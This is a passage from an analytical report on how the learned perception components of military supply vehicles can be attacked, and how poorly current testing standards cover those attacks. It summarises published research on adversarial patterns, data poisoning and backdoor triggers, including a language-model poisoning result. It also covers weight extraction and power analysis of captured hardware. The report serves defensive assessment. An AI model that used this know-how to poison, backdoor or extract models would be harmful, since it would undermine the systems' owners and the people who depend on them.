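The sceptics' strongest argument is cost. If the opponent only wants to stop the supply vehicle, a felled tree is cheaper than a computed pattern and works whatever model the vehicle runs. A person standing in the way can also stop it, as Bates and Akram noted. Smoke or paint can block a camera's view, and an inflatable vehicle may attract a strike drone without any adversarial design. The RAND study left decoys to future work, so its numbers can't be used to compare these methods.

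Adversarial patterns have an advantage over obstacles, smoke and paint if the opponent wants the vehicle to keep moving. A terrain classifier that labels water as firm ground might lead the vehicle into a bog or an ambush, which a tree in its path won't do. Smoke and paint also produce obviously poor images, so the vehicle can detect the problem and slow down. An adversarial pattern can leave the image sharp and the model's confidence high, much as spoofing gives a satellite receiver a false position without a warning. The same pattern may also work against every vehicle that runs the same model.

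A software fix also depends on someone noticing the attack. Zhang and colleagues concede that attacks that hide objects are hard to spot because nothing appears to happen. If the supply vehicle ends up in a bog behind enemy lines, its owner may never recover the images that would show why.

### Evidence from the battlefield

The accounts of the V2U, the Molniya and ground-robot losses in Ukraine contain no confirmed case of a computed pattern defeating a military vehicle's perception in combat. The nearest example is the plastic sheeting around propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia, an improvised camouflage whose success rate is unknown.

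Such a case would be difficult to confirm. A drone may miss its target because of jamming, wind, a worn motor or an ordinary recognition error, and the crash may destroy the recording. Both armies would also have good reason to keep a successful pattern secret. For the army using it, publicity would help the opponent retrain its models.

The absence of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence that the threat is small. Nobody can estimate from combat data how often the supply vehicle would meet such an attack, but an assessor can still measure the effect of one by driving the complete vehicle past test objects at the distances, speeds and light levels of its route.

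## Attacks on training data, model files and captured vehicles

An evasion attack leaves the model unchanged. An opponent can also tamper with a model during development or copy it from a captured vehicle. Either attack can affect every vehicle that runs the model.

### From the first image to the vehicle

Developers usually build a model like the supply vehicle's obstacle detector from pretrained weights, which another organisation has trained on a large, general collection of images. They fine-tune those weights on a smaller, labelled set that shows tracks, soldiers and military vehicles. They then compress the model, for example by rounding its weights to fewer digits, so that it runs fast enough on a small computer. A technician loads the resulting file onto the vehicle and later replaces it with updated versions.

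Several of the warning signs below involve a hash, a short code computed from a file that changes if anyone alters the file.

| Stage | Who could tamper | What a defender might see |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Owners of the websites that host the images; the enemy, who appears in combat footage; archive staff | Files that don't match their recorded hashes; images nobody can trace |
| Labelling | Contractors; soldiers who label images in the field | One person's labels differ from everyone else's for one class or place |
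| Pretrained weights | The original developer; anyone who can replace the download | A hash that differs from the published one; often nothing |
| Fine-tuning | Engineers; an intruder on the training computer | Training runs nobody ordered; images missing from the records |
| Compression | The supplier of the conversion software | Unusually large differences between outputs before and after |
| Loading and updates | Workshop staff; the supplier's technicians; an intruder on the data link | A file that differs from the tested one; an unexplained restart |

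A matching hash shows only that a file hasn't changed since someone recorded its hash. The hash will still match if the developer of the pretrained weights was dishonest or unknowingly used tampered data. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) concluded in the workshop report *Assured Autonomy* that autonomous systems inherit the weaknesses of a deep supply chain that their developers can't control.

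Tampering with public image collections can be cheap. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, explains that many collections are lists of web addresses, some of them on expired domains. Anyone who buys such a domain controls what later users of the list download from it. The guidance estimates that gaining enough control to poison a collection effectively often costs about $1,000, and in some cases only $60. It gives the $60 figure for a collection called COYO-700M, whereas the survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) gives it for poisoning 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. An attacker can also edit a public site such as Wikipedia just before a scheduled copy is made, so that the copy preserves the edit even if editors soon reverse it.

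Combat footage is closer to what a military model needs, but it is hard to check. *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026) reports that the contractor Enabled Intelligence will train drone models on 500,000 hours of it. One person watching 2,000 hours a year would need 250 years to watch it all. The Russian defence ministry has also set up a service that gives drone developers combat data, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Gives Drone Developers Access to a Large Video Dataset*. If many developers use the same archive, a single act of tampering can affect all their models.

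Scraped footage carries an additional risk because the other side may have published it. CNA's *Russian team 'misused' Claude AI to train a killer drone* (2026) describes a small Russian team that trained targeting software on scraped Ukrainian combat videos, sorted into "enemy" and "friendly". Nobody has established where the videos came from. A team that trains on scraped footage lets its opponent choose part of the training set without breaking into its systems, although there is no sign that Ukraine exploited this.

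The Norwegian work on Tor illustrates weaknesses in the last step, loading. Kaasen and colleagues list tampering with configuration files as a threat, because these files set timeouts and control which messages pass between parts of the software. Changes take effect only after a restart, but the researchers note that an attacker could force one by interfering with the generator. Software usually loads a model at start-up as well, so an unexplained restart is a reason to check the model file. The owner can't always do this, because only Milrem can access the computer that runs Milrem's code.

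### Why a backdoor can pass an accuracy test

Data poisoning can plant a backdoor in a model or make the model perform worse. Someone with access to a finished model can also plant a backdoor by training it further, without altering the developers' data.

Suppose a labeller marks a tenth of the soft-ground images as firm. The terrain classifier will probably make more mistakes on soft ground, and a test with correct labels should reveal them. But developers often take the test images from the same collection, so about a tenth of the soft-ground test images would also be mislabelled. The test would then count correct answers on those images as errors. Someone has to collect and label a separate test set to find the fault.

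A backdoor is harder to find, even with correct labels. If $f$ is the model, $x$ a clean image with correct label $y$, and $T(x)$ the same image with the trigger added, the attacker wants

$$f(x) = y \quad\text{and}\quad f(T(x)) = t$$

where $t$ is the wrong answer the attacker has chosen. The two aims hardly conflict. Training favours whatever lowers the loss, and a rule that applies only when the trigger is present costs nothing on clean images. The attacker doesn't need to control the training either. *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026), which studies image classifiers, assumes an attacker who can change part of the training data but has no access to the network or the training procedure.

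If a detector gets 95 per cent of 10,000 test images right and one of those images contains the trigger, getting that image wrong lowers the score by 0.01 percentage points. Chance alone makes the score vary by about 0.2 points from one set of 10,000 images to another. If no test image contains the trigger, the backdoor does not affect the score.

### How much poisoned data it takes

*CIS-BA* (2025) tested a backdoor in YOLO-v3, an older object detector from the same family as the one in Scaleout's drone. The trigger was a person holding an umbrella overhead. The attack's success rate rose with the share of poisoned images and levelled off once that share passed 0.9 per cent, which would be 180 images in a training set of 20,000. Ordinary detection remained stable throughout.

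Triggers can also work under changing outdoor conditions. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) placed a traffic cone at different positions in four real driving scenes with varied lighting and backgrounds, where pedestrians or vehicles sometimes blocked part of the view. The compromised model failed to detect the lane correctly each time, but four scenes are too few to estimate how often the attack would work on real roads. *DETOUR* (2026) used an ordinary mug as the trigger for an object detector, and it worked across varying distances and viewing angles. Such a trigger may be more dependable than a printed patch that works only from certain positions.

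Testers may accidentally discover a backdoor that is triggered by an everyday object. A backdoor that responds to traffic cones, for example, would soon show up in road trials. Using a rare object makes accidental discovery less likely, but the attacker then has to bring that object to the vehicle's route.

*BadDreamer* (2026) gives the most detailed figures. It attacked a world model, a network that predicts how a driving scene will develop, by poisoning 2.5 or 5 per cent of the fine-tuning data. The attack was considerably stronger at 5 per cent. The trigger was a delivery rider in a yellow helmet. With the trigger present, the attack succeeded against the world model in 92.5 per cent of cases and against the complete driving system in 86.2 per cent. Without the trigger, the error in the predicted path was about the same as for an unpoisoned model.

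Similar-looking objects also set off the backdoor, though less often. The attack on the complete system succeeded in 24.6 per cent of cases with a rider in blue and 31.4 per cent with a yellow bicycle. Testers might therefore have noticed something wrong without knowing the exact trigger, but only if they had suspected riders and tried many kinds.

These percentages don't show whether an attack's success depends on the share of poisoned data or the number of poisoned examples. For language models, it seems to depend on the number. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that compromising models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters took nearly the same number of poisoned documents, even though the larger models trained on up to 20 times as much clean data. The survey puts that number at 250. If detectors behave in the same way, the 180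 images in the example could also compromise a model trained on 2 million images, of which they would make up 0.009 per cent. The vehicle experiments don't show whether detectors do, and the language-model result may not apply to them because text and camera images differ in many ways.

The NSA guidance recommends adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples when there are few of them. The language-model result casts doubt on how much protection this gives. In the same study, further training on clean data weakened the attack only somewhat, so fine-tuning may not remove a backdoor from pretrained weights.

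Nobody has publicly shown any of these attacks against a fielded military vehicle. According to DARPA's *SABER* programme page, researchers have confirmed the theoretical risks of data poisoning and model theft, but nobody has demonstrated such attacks in operational settings. A backdoor is also hard to use in war. The attacker has to get the poisoned data into the right training set, hope that later processing doesn't remove its effect, and then place the trigger where the vehicle will see it, perhaps years later. The experiments mostly skip these steps because the researchers controlled both the data and the test.

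### Copying a model through its answers

To extract a model by query, an opponent must be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. In the simpler version, the opponent collects the model's outputs for many images and trains a substitute model on them, and can then use the substitute to design evasion attacks.

A more ambitious version calculates the weights themselves. Many networks replace negative sums with zero, so their output changes slope wherever an internal sum crosses zero. An attacker who finds enough of these points can work backwards to the weights. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) did this for a network with eight hidden layers of 16 units each, trained on images of handwritten digits. An earlier method had failed beyond the third hidden layer. The new one recovered at least 93 per cent of the effective weights in each deeper layer, assuming the attacker had already recovered all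 earlier layers perfectly.

That network has about 14,500 weights, compared with roughly three million in YOLOv8 Nano. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) reports that such attacks also depend on high-precision arithmetic, usually 64-bit, and so don't apply to the larger 16-bit image networks studied in the paper. An attacker is therefore unlikely at present to recover the exact weights of a vehicle's detector by querying it.

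Even a substitute model is hard to train from a distance, because an opponent watching the supply vehicle can see it turn or stop but can't see the detector's boxes and confidence scores. Someone who can use the supplier's test server, or who has taken a computer from a vehicle, gets far more information from each image.

### What a captured vehicle gives away

Armies should expect to lose some vehicles to capture. Suppose the supply vehicle's fleet loses a vehicle on 7 per cent of missions, close to the loss rate of the Ukrainian company with 38 lost robots, and the enemy captures one lost vehicle in five. The chance of capture is then 1.4 per cent per mission. After 100 independent missions, the chance that the enemy has at least one vehicle is 1 − 0.986¹⁰⁰, or about 76 per cent. The one-in-five figure is a guess, but the chance would still be about 50 per cent if it were one in ten.

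An enemy who recovers a vehicle can copy its model if the storage is not encrypted. Kramer (2026) reported in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that the storage on the module from the Molniya drone was unencrypted. Supply vehicles carry no warhead of their own, so they will often leave more for the enemy to recover than a strike drone does.

Several weapons use the same hardware. *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI* (Khrystoforov, 2025) describes a Jetson Orin and an infrared camera in an attack drone that Ukrainian forces shot down in Sumy Oblast. Tom's Hardware counts four Russian weapon families with the module, including a cruise missile, and gives a starting price of $249. Investigators who have learned to read one module can use the same knowledge on others, and they can buy identical hardware to run what they copy.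 However, weapons with the same hardware may run different models.

An enemy that captured the supply vehicle could obtain the map of surveyed routes, the planner's hand-written rules and both learned components. It could then run the software on a bench, test any number of objects and see exactly how the obstacle detector scored each one. Every other vehicle with the same model would then face white-box attacks. The advantage to the enemy depends on the model. Such knowledge mattered little against RAND's small classifier but a great deal for the most refined *FlyTrap* patterns.

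Encryption makes copying harder, but an opponent with the device can also measure its power consumption while it runs, which varies slightly with the numbers the chip is processing. In power analysis, an attacker records these measurements over many runs and checks which guesses at a secret value best fit the recordings, called traces.

Qaiss and colleagues simulated this attack on complete, trained networks and gave the attacker noise-free measurements. The table shows how many traces the attacker needed to make an approximate copy as accurate as the original.

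| Network | Layers | Traces needed without noise |
|---|---|---|
| Simple image network | 8 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | More than 200,000 |

The number of traces required grew exponentially with the number of layers. Exact recovery was harder and could take more than 150,000 traces even for simple networks. One reason is that when a network adds a small number to a much larger one, rounding can make several different weights give the same result, so an attacker can't tell them apart from the measurements. With realistic noise, extracting only the first layer took more than ten million traces. At 30 milliseconds per image, an enemy with a captured computer could collect ten million in about three and a half days, but reaching the deeper layers would take far more.

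If a vehicle stores its model encrypted and keeps the key on board, an enemy would probably attack the key rather than the weights. In the same noise-free setting, the attacker needed fewer than ten traces to recover a key for AES, a standard encryption method. Real chips are noisier and some have countermeasures, but the comparison suggests that the difficulty of extracting weights doesn't protect a model whose key is exposed. Compressed models may also be more susceptible to extraction, according to *A Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Distributed Computing Environments* (2025).

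Ukrainian specialists told The Kyiv Independent (*Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones*, 2026) that developing a countermeasure to a captured drone usually takes four to six months, while Russia may modify the drone again after two or three. These estimates cover drones as a whole, and copying an unencrypted model should be much quicker than identifying a chip whose markings have been scratched off. Still, an army may make a captured copy less useful by replacing its models often. It would have to check this by designing attacks on the old model and trying them on the new one, because models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights may share the same weaknesses.

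Ukrainian crews recover stranded robots and reuse their parts. If a robot has spent a night near enemy positions, someone may have altered its files, so technicians should compare them with the tested versions before putting its computer in another vehicle.

### Retraining during a war

Armies can't avoid these risks by freezing a model after its first acceptance test. The Estonian company KrattWorks expected its Ghost Dragon drone to last about six months in Ukraine before needing a redesign, but it became obsolete within three, according to IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming*. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reports that drones with learned components still depend on people to modify and train their models for new or complex environments.

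Retraining data often comes from places where the enemy is active. Beskrestnov has claimed that Russia uses its V2U drones to train its neural network, though TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian Molniya drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* notes that there is no independent confirmation. If he is right, Ukrainian decoys that fool a V2U today may end up in the training data for the next version. Whether they make that version better or worse depends on whether someone labels them correctly.

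According to the NSA guidance, developers need to verify and validate a model each time new data or user feedback goes into it. This is sound advice, but testing takes up valuable time in wartime. If a model stays useful for three months and a full test takes three weeks, testing uses up almost a quarter of its useful life. Shorter tests miss more tampering. If a check catches nine in ten tampered updates and an opponent tampers with every monthly update, the chance of catching all twelve in a year is 0.9¹², or about 28 per cent.

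According to the guidance, a gradual loss of performance also probably means that conditions have drifted away from the training data, while an abrupt change more likely means tampering. This rule is less reliable on a battlefield, where the first snowfall can change every image overnight and a careful opponent can spread its tampering over several updates. A backdoor may cause no visible change until its trigger appears.

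### Local and federated training

The ground stations that Scaleout describes use federated training. They send changes in the model's weights, instead of images, to a central server, which combines them into a new shared model. Hellander, the head of Scaleout, argues in *Britain is racing to build killer drones* that this is safer, because an opponent can intercept sensitive data on its way to an outside server and a central archive is an attractive target. His company sells such systems, but the argument has merit. An intruder at one station gets one battalion's images instead of the whole army's, and the stations don't have to send hours of video over a poor radio link.

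The disadvantage is that the server's operators don't see the images. If a soldier labels a bog as firm ground, or an intruder relabels it, a central team with the images could spot the error. With federated training, the team sees only a list of numbers. In the simplest scheme, the server adds the average of the changes $\Delta_k$ from $K$ stations to the existing weights $w$:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Delta_k$$

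When the server averages the model changes from 20 stations, each change gets a weight of one twentieth. A plain average doesn't limit the size of a change, so a single compromised station can outweigh the others by sending a very large one. An unusually large change is a warning sign. The server can cap the size of each change, but a compromised station that stays below the cap can still push the model in the same direction in every round.

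A battalion could also train its own model and share nothing, which would confine any poisoning to that battalion's vehicles. But the model would learn from less data, and each battalion's model would need its own accuracy test for every round of updates.

Hellander's other safeguard, a person who can shut the system down, helps only if the radio works and something looks wrong in time.

Filtering out suspicious contributions is also difficult because legitimate ones can be unusual. If only one of twenty battalions has had snow, its changes will differ from the others'. If the server discards them as possible poisoning, the whole fleet will lack training on snow images when snow reaches the other battalions.

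## Why learned components are less well protected

A supplier can claim that the supply vehicle's hull stops a particular rifle round fired from 30 m, or that its computer box provides 60 dB of shielding, and a laboratory can check either claim. Suppliers have no comparable way to state how well an obstacle detector resists deception. The table compares what an assessor can currently ask for in each attack class.

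| | Kinetic | Electromagnetic | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated threat level | Named ammunition, speed and distance, or mass of explosive | Peak field for nuclear pulse and radio fields; buyer chooses the level for microwave weapons | None agreed |
| Physical model of the threat | Mass, speed and material of a projectile; blast pressure | Field strength, frequency, duration; for jamming, jammer power relative to signal power | Limits on pixel changes, which match few attacks outdoors |
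| Test method | Standard firing and mine tests, then live fire at a complete vehicle | Standard exposure to fields and injected currents | Each programme or research team designs its own |
| Acceptance criterion | No hole in a metal sheet behind the armour; loads on dummies below injury limits | Equipment works normally during exposure, with a margin if it is safety-critical | Usually accuracy on clean images; no agreed pass mark under attack |
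| Accredited testers | Independent laboratories | Independent laboratories; certified military spectrum teams | Certified red teams for network attacks, but none specifically for learned components |
| Retest after change | New designs and fixes need new tests | New cables and openings need new tests, which workshops may skip | Every retraining could need one; each programme sets its own triggers |

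The two conventional columns also have gaps, notably for shaped charges and microwave weapons, but a buyer can fill them by specifying a number in the contract, such as a field strength in volts per metre. To specify a detector that resists printed patterns, the buyer would first have to decide what to measure.

### Two US test manuals

The Pentagon's operational test office issued two relevant manuals on 9 December 2024. The general one, DoD Manual 5000.99, covers survivability testing for all kinds of systems. It sorts threats into five categories: kinetic; cyber; electromagnetic (including directed energy); chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (including nuclear pulse); and "other", which includes "AI-based threats".

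That phrase most naturally describes enemy weapons that use AI, such as a drone swarm, rather than attacks on the US military's own AI. The manual covers attacks on AI in a separate table of attack surfaces, which lists data poisoning and other attacks for planners to "consider".

The detailed instructions for test plans set specific requirements for the four named categories but have no corresponding entry for attacks on learned components. For kinetic threats, planners must justify the number and type of shots. For cyber threats, they must test from several starting points, such as with and without physical access to the system, and scan at least for the flaws in a national database. For electromagnetic threats, they must draw on results from the military standards.

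Jamming shows what such an entry could contain. Test teams have to report the jam-to-signal ratio at which a jamming technique starts to cause harm, and how long the harm takes to appear. The ratio compares the jammer's power at the receiver, $P_J$, with the power of the wanted signal, $P_S$:

$$J/S = 10 \log_{10}\frac{P_J}{P_S}$$

If a jammer must be 1,000 times as strong as the signal to make the supply vehicle's radio fail, the radio's limit is 30 dB. Raising the limit to 40 dB forces the opponent to use ten times the power or bring the same jammer to about a third of the distance. An assessor can compare two radios on this scale without knowing how either works. Manual 5000.99 also calls for testers to find the limits of the environment in which a system still works with a stated probability of success. This applies equally to obstacle detectors and radios, but the manual gives no unit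 for measuring a detector's environment.

The second manual, the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (number 5000.101, 2024), is specific to AI and requires live fire testing to include data poisoning, interrogation, evasion and extraction. This is firmer than "consider", since a test plan without any evasion attack fails to comply. But the manual's procedures don't specify how strong the attack must be or what result counts as a pass. A team that tapes one printed pattern to a post and a team that spends six months designing patterns with full knowledge of the model could both report that they had tested against evasion.

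The definitions are also loose. The glossary defines extraction as retrieving information or features from data with AI techniques, which describes ordinary data analysis rather than an enemy copying a model. Its definition of interrogation, querying an AI system for information, comes closer. An assessor should therefore ask what a supplier did under each heading.

Other parts of the manual would help a great deal if programmes followed them. Test organisations have to keep an independent set of test data that the developer never sees and that shares no examples with the developer's data. This could expose labelling errors that the developer's own test set also contains. Testers also have to consider whether compressing a model for a smaller computer changes its behaviour. They need access to training data and technical specifications, which the programme manager has to get from the supplier.

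Manual 5000.101 mainly covers supervised learning, in which a model trains on labelled examples. The supply vehicle's terrain classifier and obstacle detector are both trained this way. The manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error, but an update is planned once test procedures for them mature. If the vehicle's developers added a vision-language model to handle unusual obstacles, that model would probably fall outside the manual, even though written signs steered such models very effectively in the *CHAI* experiments.

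Neither manual appears to have changed since. *DoW Manuals & Publications*, the Department of War's official list, has entries up to 10 July 2026 and shows both in their original form. A newer manual on earlier stages of testing, *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (Department of War, 2026), took effect in February 2026. Its entry on AI tells teams to consider poisoned training data, poisoned model parameters and model extraction. It doesn't name evasion or set any levels. It does make one practical improvement by requiring test teams to run planned tests even when they already know that a component will fail.

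### What legislators and allies have added

Congress has recently passed several rules on the security of military AI, but they mostly cover software and suppliers. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (U.S. Congress, 2025), part of the annual defence authorisation act, became law on 18 December 2025 and gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days to put a department-wide AI security policy in place. The policy must address threats including model tampering, extraction, supply-chain attacks and malicious instructions hidden in a model's input.

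The list does not include evasion, though it is not exhaustive. Hidden instructions would cover a roadside sign that tells a vision-language model to proceed, but not a pattern that makes the obstacle detector miss a rock. The statute and Manual 5000.101 therefore omit different threats, and a vehicle with both kinds of model would need both documents.

The same section requires a report to Congress on current practice and its gaps by 31 August 2026. The department had not yet submitted the report three weeks before the deadline, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*.

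A neighbouring provision, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (U.S. Congress, 2025), requires a security framework for contractors that develop, store or host military AI. The framework covers data poisoning, tampering and theft, and the assets to be protected include model weights and training data. Requirements must be proportional to the harm that theft or tampering would cause, with priority given to the most capable AI systems. A small obstacle detector might therefore rank low even if a whole fleet depended on it. The Secretary must also weigh security against slower development.

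Section 1533 could matter more for testing. According to ARI's *Five AI policy wins in the NDAA*, the section sets up a team to create a standard framework for assessing the department's AI models. ARI is an advocacy group that lobbied for parts of the act, which is a reason to discount its praise somewhat. Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, warns that the framework may be less focused on safety than the text of the law suggests.

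In May 2026, subcommittee proposals for the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* included a programme to report, track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities. They would also require the department to update its policy on autonomous weapons with requirements for testing and rapid revalidation. Incident reports would help to show how often fielded models fail under attack, which nobody currently knows. The proposals also include a framework to deploy AI models faster, which would leave testers with less time.

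Public allied rules also focus more on responsibilities than on threat levels. The reliability principle in NATO's 2021 AI strategy calls for testing the safety, security and robustness of AI throughout its life. In Britain, the Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, makes designated senior officers responsible for how their organisations use it. Such rules can make someone ask for a test, but they don't give two countries the same test and the same passing result for a detector, as NATO's armour agreement does for a hull.

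### No agreed measure of a hostile input

Armour and shielding tests rely on physical scales, such as kinetic energy. A rifle bullet of about 9.5 g at 833 m/s carries roughly 3.3 kJ. Plate that stops it will usually stop slower bullets of the same type, so one test covers many weaker threats.

Research on evasion uses a number that looks similar, $\varepsilon$, which is the most an attacker may change any pixel value. But that limit applies to edits to the image file and doesn't fit printed patches, mirrors, false heat sources or written signs. A detector could therefore pass a test at a given $\varepsilon$ and still fail when an attacker puts up a poster.

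Defence ministries could instead agree on physical limits, such as any flat printed object up to 1 m wide and at least 5 m from the vehicle. NATO made a comparable choice when it picked a few rounds to represent all small-arms ammunition.

Size limits would still leave a huge number of possible attacks. A patch 1 m wide fills about 100 by 100 pixels at 10 m. With three colour values per pixel and 256 levels for each, that allows about 10⁷²⁰⁰⁰ different patterns. Laboratories can test an armour plate adequately with a modest number of shots because only a few things vary, such as speed, angle and point of impact. A patch test covers only the patterns that the testers think of or compute, so a pass partly depends on the testers' skill. An agreed limit would make results comparable, but only a mathematical guarantee could show that a detector resists every pattern within the limit.

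This is the best-supported explanation for the gap. It directly accounts for the missing threat level. Without a threat level, nobody knows what the component has to withstand, so nobody can define an acceptance criterion.

### Opponents who adapt

Armour and electronic warfare also face attackers who change their methods to beat each defence, so adaptation, another common explanation, does not by itself account for the weaker protection of learned components. Opponents of armour switch to armour-piercing rounds or fly a shaped charge into the thin roof. Jammers change their signals, but electronic-warfare engineers have still built a measurable discipline around them. Under DoD Manual 5000.99, testers should evaluate how well the services can update the signal libraries on their platforms and distribute the new versions.

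Attackers need fewer resources to adapt to learned components than to armour. An opponent who captures the supply vehicle can fire at its armour and learn which rifle it stops, but must then supply a heavier gun to every unit. Someone who copies the detector can use an ordinary computer to search for a pattern that fools it, test the pattern on the copy and send the file to a printer. The European Leadership Network's *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI enabled military systems* makes a similar point about cyberattacks, which often take less expertise and fewer resources than designing and training the systems they target.

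Attackers adapt quickly, so a certificate for a learned component may soon lose its value. That doesn't explain why nobody issues one, because a certificate could describe which adaptive attacks the testers tried, how much they knew about the model and how long they spent.

### Accuracy lost to robustness

According to the European Leadership Network, making AI resilient to failure often reduces its performance, and fixing one weakness may worsen another.

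An invented example shows why a developer might decline the trade. Suppose the standard obstacle detector misses 2 per cent of ordinary obstacles and 80 per cent of those that an opponent has disguised. A hardened version misses 5 per cent and 40 per cent. If one obstacle in a hundred is disguised, the standard detector misses about 2.8 per cent of all obstacles:

$$0.99 \times 0.02 + 0.01 \times 0.80 \approx 0.028$$

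The hardened version misses about 5.4 per cent. It becomes the better choice only when more than about 7 per cent of obstacles are disguised. That threshold assumes all misses are equally harmful. If disguised obstacles mostly stand beside ambushes, the hardened version is worth having even when a much smaller share of obstacles is disguised.

Armour has a similar drawback, because its weight reduces cargo capacity even on quiet trips. An army can still choose armour, because the standard specifies how much protection the weight provides. Lost accuracy helps to explain why developers choose weak protection, but it doesn't explain the lack of standards. That lack may make the problem worse, since a buyer can see the lost accuracy in any test report but has no accepted figure for the robustness gained.

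### Models that change

A steel plate of the same design and quality as the tested one should perform in much the same way, but a model retrained on last month's images has new weights, so the old test results may no longer apply. Even an exact repeat of the training can produce a different model, and Manual 5000.101 tells testers to allow for this.

The manual requires test plans to state how often models retrain and which tests to repeat. But each programme manager writes the criteria for when a fielded system needs new operational and live fire tests. A manager under pressure to deliver could set these criteria so high that monthly updates never trigger new tests.

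If an acceptance test took 300 runs of ten minutes each, retesting after each monthly update would take 50 hours on the test track, or 600 hours a year. A large fleet could justify that much testing, but a unit that trains its own model for a dozen vehicles probably couldn't.

A model corrected by retraining can reach a whole fleet much faster than new armour can. Frequent retraining makes earlier evidence out of date, but it doesn't necessarily leave the vehicle less protected.

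### A young field with few confirmed attacks

Some of the differences in the table seem to exist simply because AI testing is new. The Pentagon's research and engineering office describes the methods and tools for assessing AI as "still emerging" on its page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* (Department of Defense). Its guidebook on the subject dates from 27 February 2025, according to DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, whereas US law has required live fire testing since 1986. As the field matures, it should gain more trained testers, better test ranges and clearer contract wording.

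Researchers have studied deceptive inputs to modern neural networks since about 2013. They have a widely used limit on pixel changes but no accepted equivalent for patches, lights, signs and heat sources. More research alone may not produce a threat level, because choosing which threats to include is partly a military decision.

Armies have detailed standards for protection against a nuclear electromagnetic pulse, even though nobody has used one against an army in war, so the lack of confirmed attacks in combat doesn't fully explain why learned components are less well protected. Armies had physical evidence of the pulse from a 1962 US nuclear test high above the Pacific, which put out some street lights in Hawaii, about 1,400 km away. Engineers could then measure and simulate the field. Experiments on learned components also show real effects, but they use different models, objects and definitions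 of success, so they don't give designers a single figure to work to.

The lack of known combat cases of machine-learning attacks probably affects budgets. An officer who has lost 38 robots to drones, mines and broken electronics has good reason to spend money on those problems first. Low spending on machine-learning defenses may then keep evidence of such attacks scarce.

Limited access is another obstacle. A laboratory can test armour with just the plate, but a full test of a learned component may also require the weights, training images and training settings, which suppliers often regard as trade secrets. Manual 5000.101 directs test organisations to help shape contracts so that they obtain these. If the buyer does not request them before signing, the testers may be able to run only a black-box test.

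### A flaw that every vehicle shares

With learned components, one weakness can also cause the loss of a whole fleet. If 100 supply vehicles each have an independent 5 per cent chance of being lost to an attack, the army loses five on average. The chance of losing more than ten is about 1 per cent, and the chance of losing all 100 is 0.05¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻¹³⁰.

Now suppose that all 100 run the same obstacle detector, and there is a 5 per cent chance that the enemy finds a flaw it can exploit against every one of them. The average loss is still five:

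$$0.05 \times 100 + 0.95 \times 0 = 5$$

But with a shared flaw, the army loses either all of its vehicles or none, and the chance of losing them all is 5 per cent. A brigade that needs at least 80 working vehicles therefore has a 5 per cent chance of falling short, which would almost never happen if the losses were independent.

Real losses would fall between these extremes. The enemy would have to place its pattern within view of each vehicle, and a commander would probably stop the fleet after the first unexplained losses. If ten vehicles leave each day and the commander halts the rest after one day, the fleet loses ten vehicles instead of 100. The other 90 stand idle until engineers find the cause and correct the model, so the brigade still has no supplies. But because the vehicles share a model, one correction repairs all of them.

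A nuclear electromagnetic pulse could disable many vehicles at once, which is one reason armies harden against it despite its rarity. A learned model shared across a fleet poses the same problem, so an assessor should consider the worst plausible fleet loss as well as the average loss per vehicle.

For the same reason, testing more vehicles reveals very little about flaws in a model if they all carry identical model files. Repeating a patch test on ten such vehicles can show the effect of differences in cameras and lighting. Repeating a fragment test on ten vehicles is more informative because it helps show how much protection varies in production.

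### Effects on deterrence and crises

The consequences could reach beyond a single fleet. In September 2026, RAND's European arm published *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (RAND, 2026), a study for the British foreign ministry that used five scenarios to examine how attacks on military AI could affect relations between states. RAND concluded that the mere perception that AI is vulnerable can undermine the credibility of British defence with adversaries and allies. If so, poor evidence does harm even when nobody attacks, because an ally can't distinguish an untested model from a weak one.

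The study also raises the problem of attribution. A bullet hole in armour shows that somebody fired, but a model may fail because of snow, a worn lens or a pattern an enemy designed to fool it. A government that guesses the cause wrongly may blame another state for an accident. Non-state groups with access to the same techniques make it even harder to identify an attacker.

RAND also found that attacks on AI may shift the balance between attack and defence in favour of the side that strikes first. Its most serious concern is that some communication systems serve both conventional and nuclear forces, so an attack meant only for the conventional part could accidentally reach nuclear command and lead to escalation. This risk could apply to an uncrewed aircraft whose sensors feed a shared warning network, but it has little to do with a supply vehicle.

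Scenarios illustrate how a crisis might unfold, not how likely it is. The claim about attack and defence is especially uncertain, since experiments on small robots and consumer drones don't reveal which side would gain in a war. RAND's practical recommendations, which don't depend on that claim, include sharing incident information with allies, reviewing serious incidents and preparing fallback options for when AI systems fail. RAND also recommends agreed channels through which rivals can clear up a suspected attack before they retaliate.

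### Whether equal protection is the right aim

Many military drones have little armour or electromagnetic hardening, so their software may not be less well protected than the rest of the vehicle. A $7,000 robot may be poorly protected against kinetic, electromagnetic and machine-learning attacks alike.

This objection is correct for many vehicles in service, but the standards still differ. The owner of a cheap robot has usually decided that certified armour isn't worth its price and weight. The buyer of a $200,000 supply vehicle can decide otherwise and order a known level of armour or shielding, but can't order an equivalent level of protection for the detector at any price.

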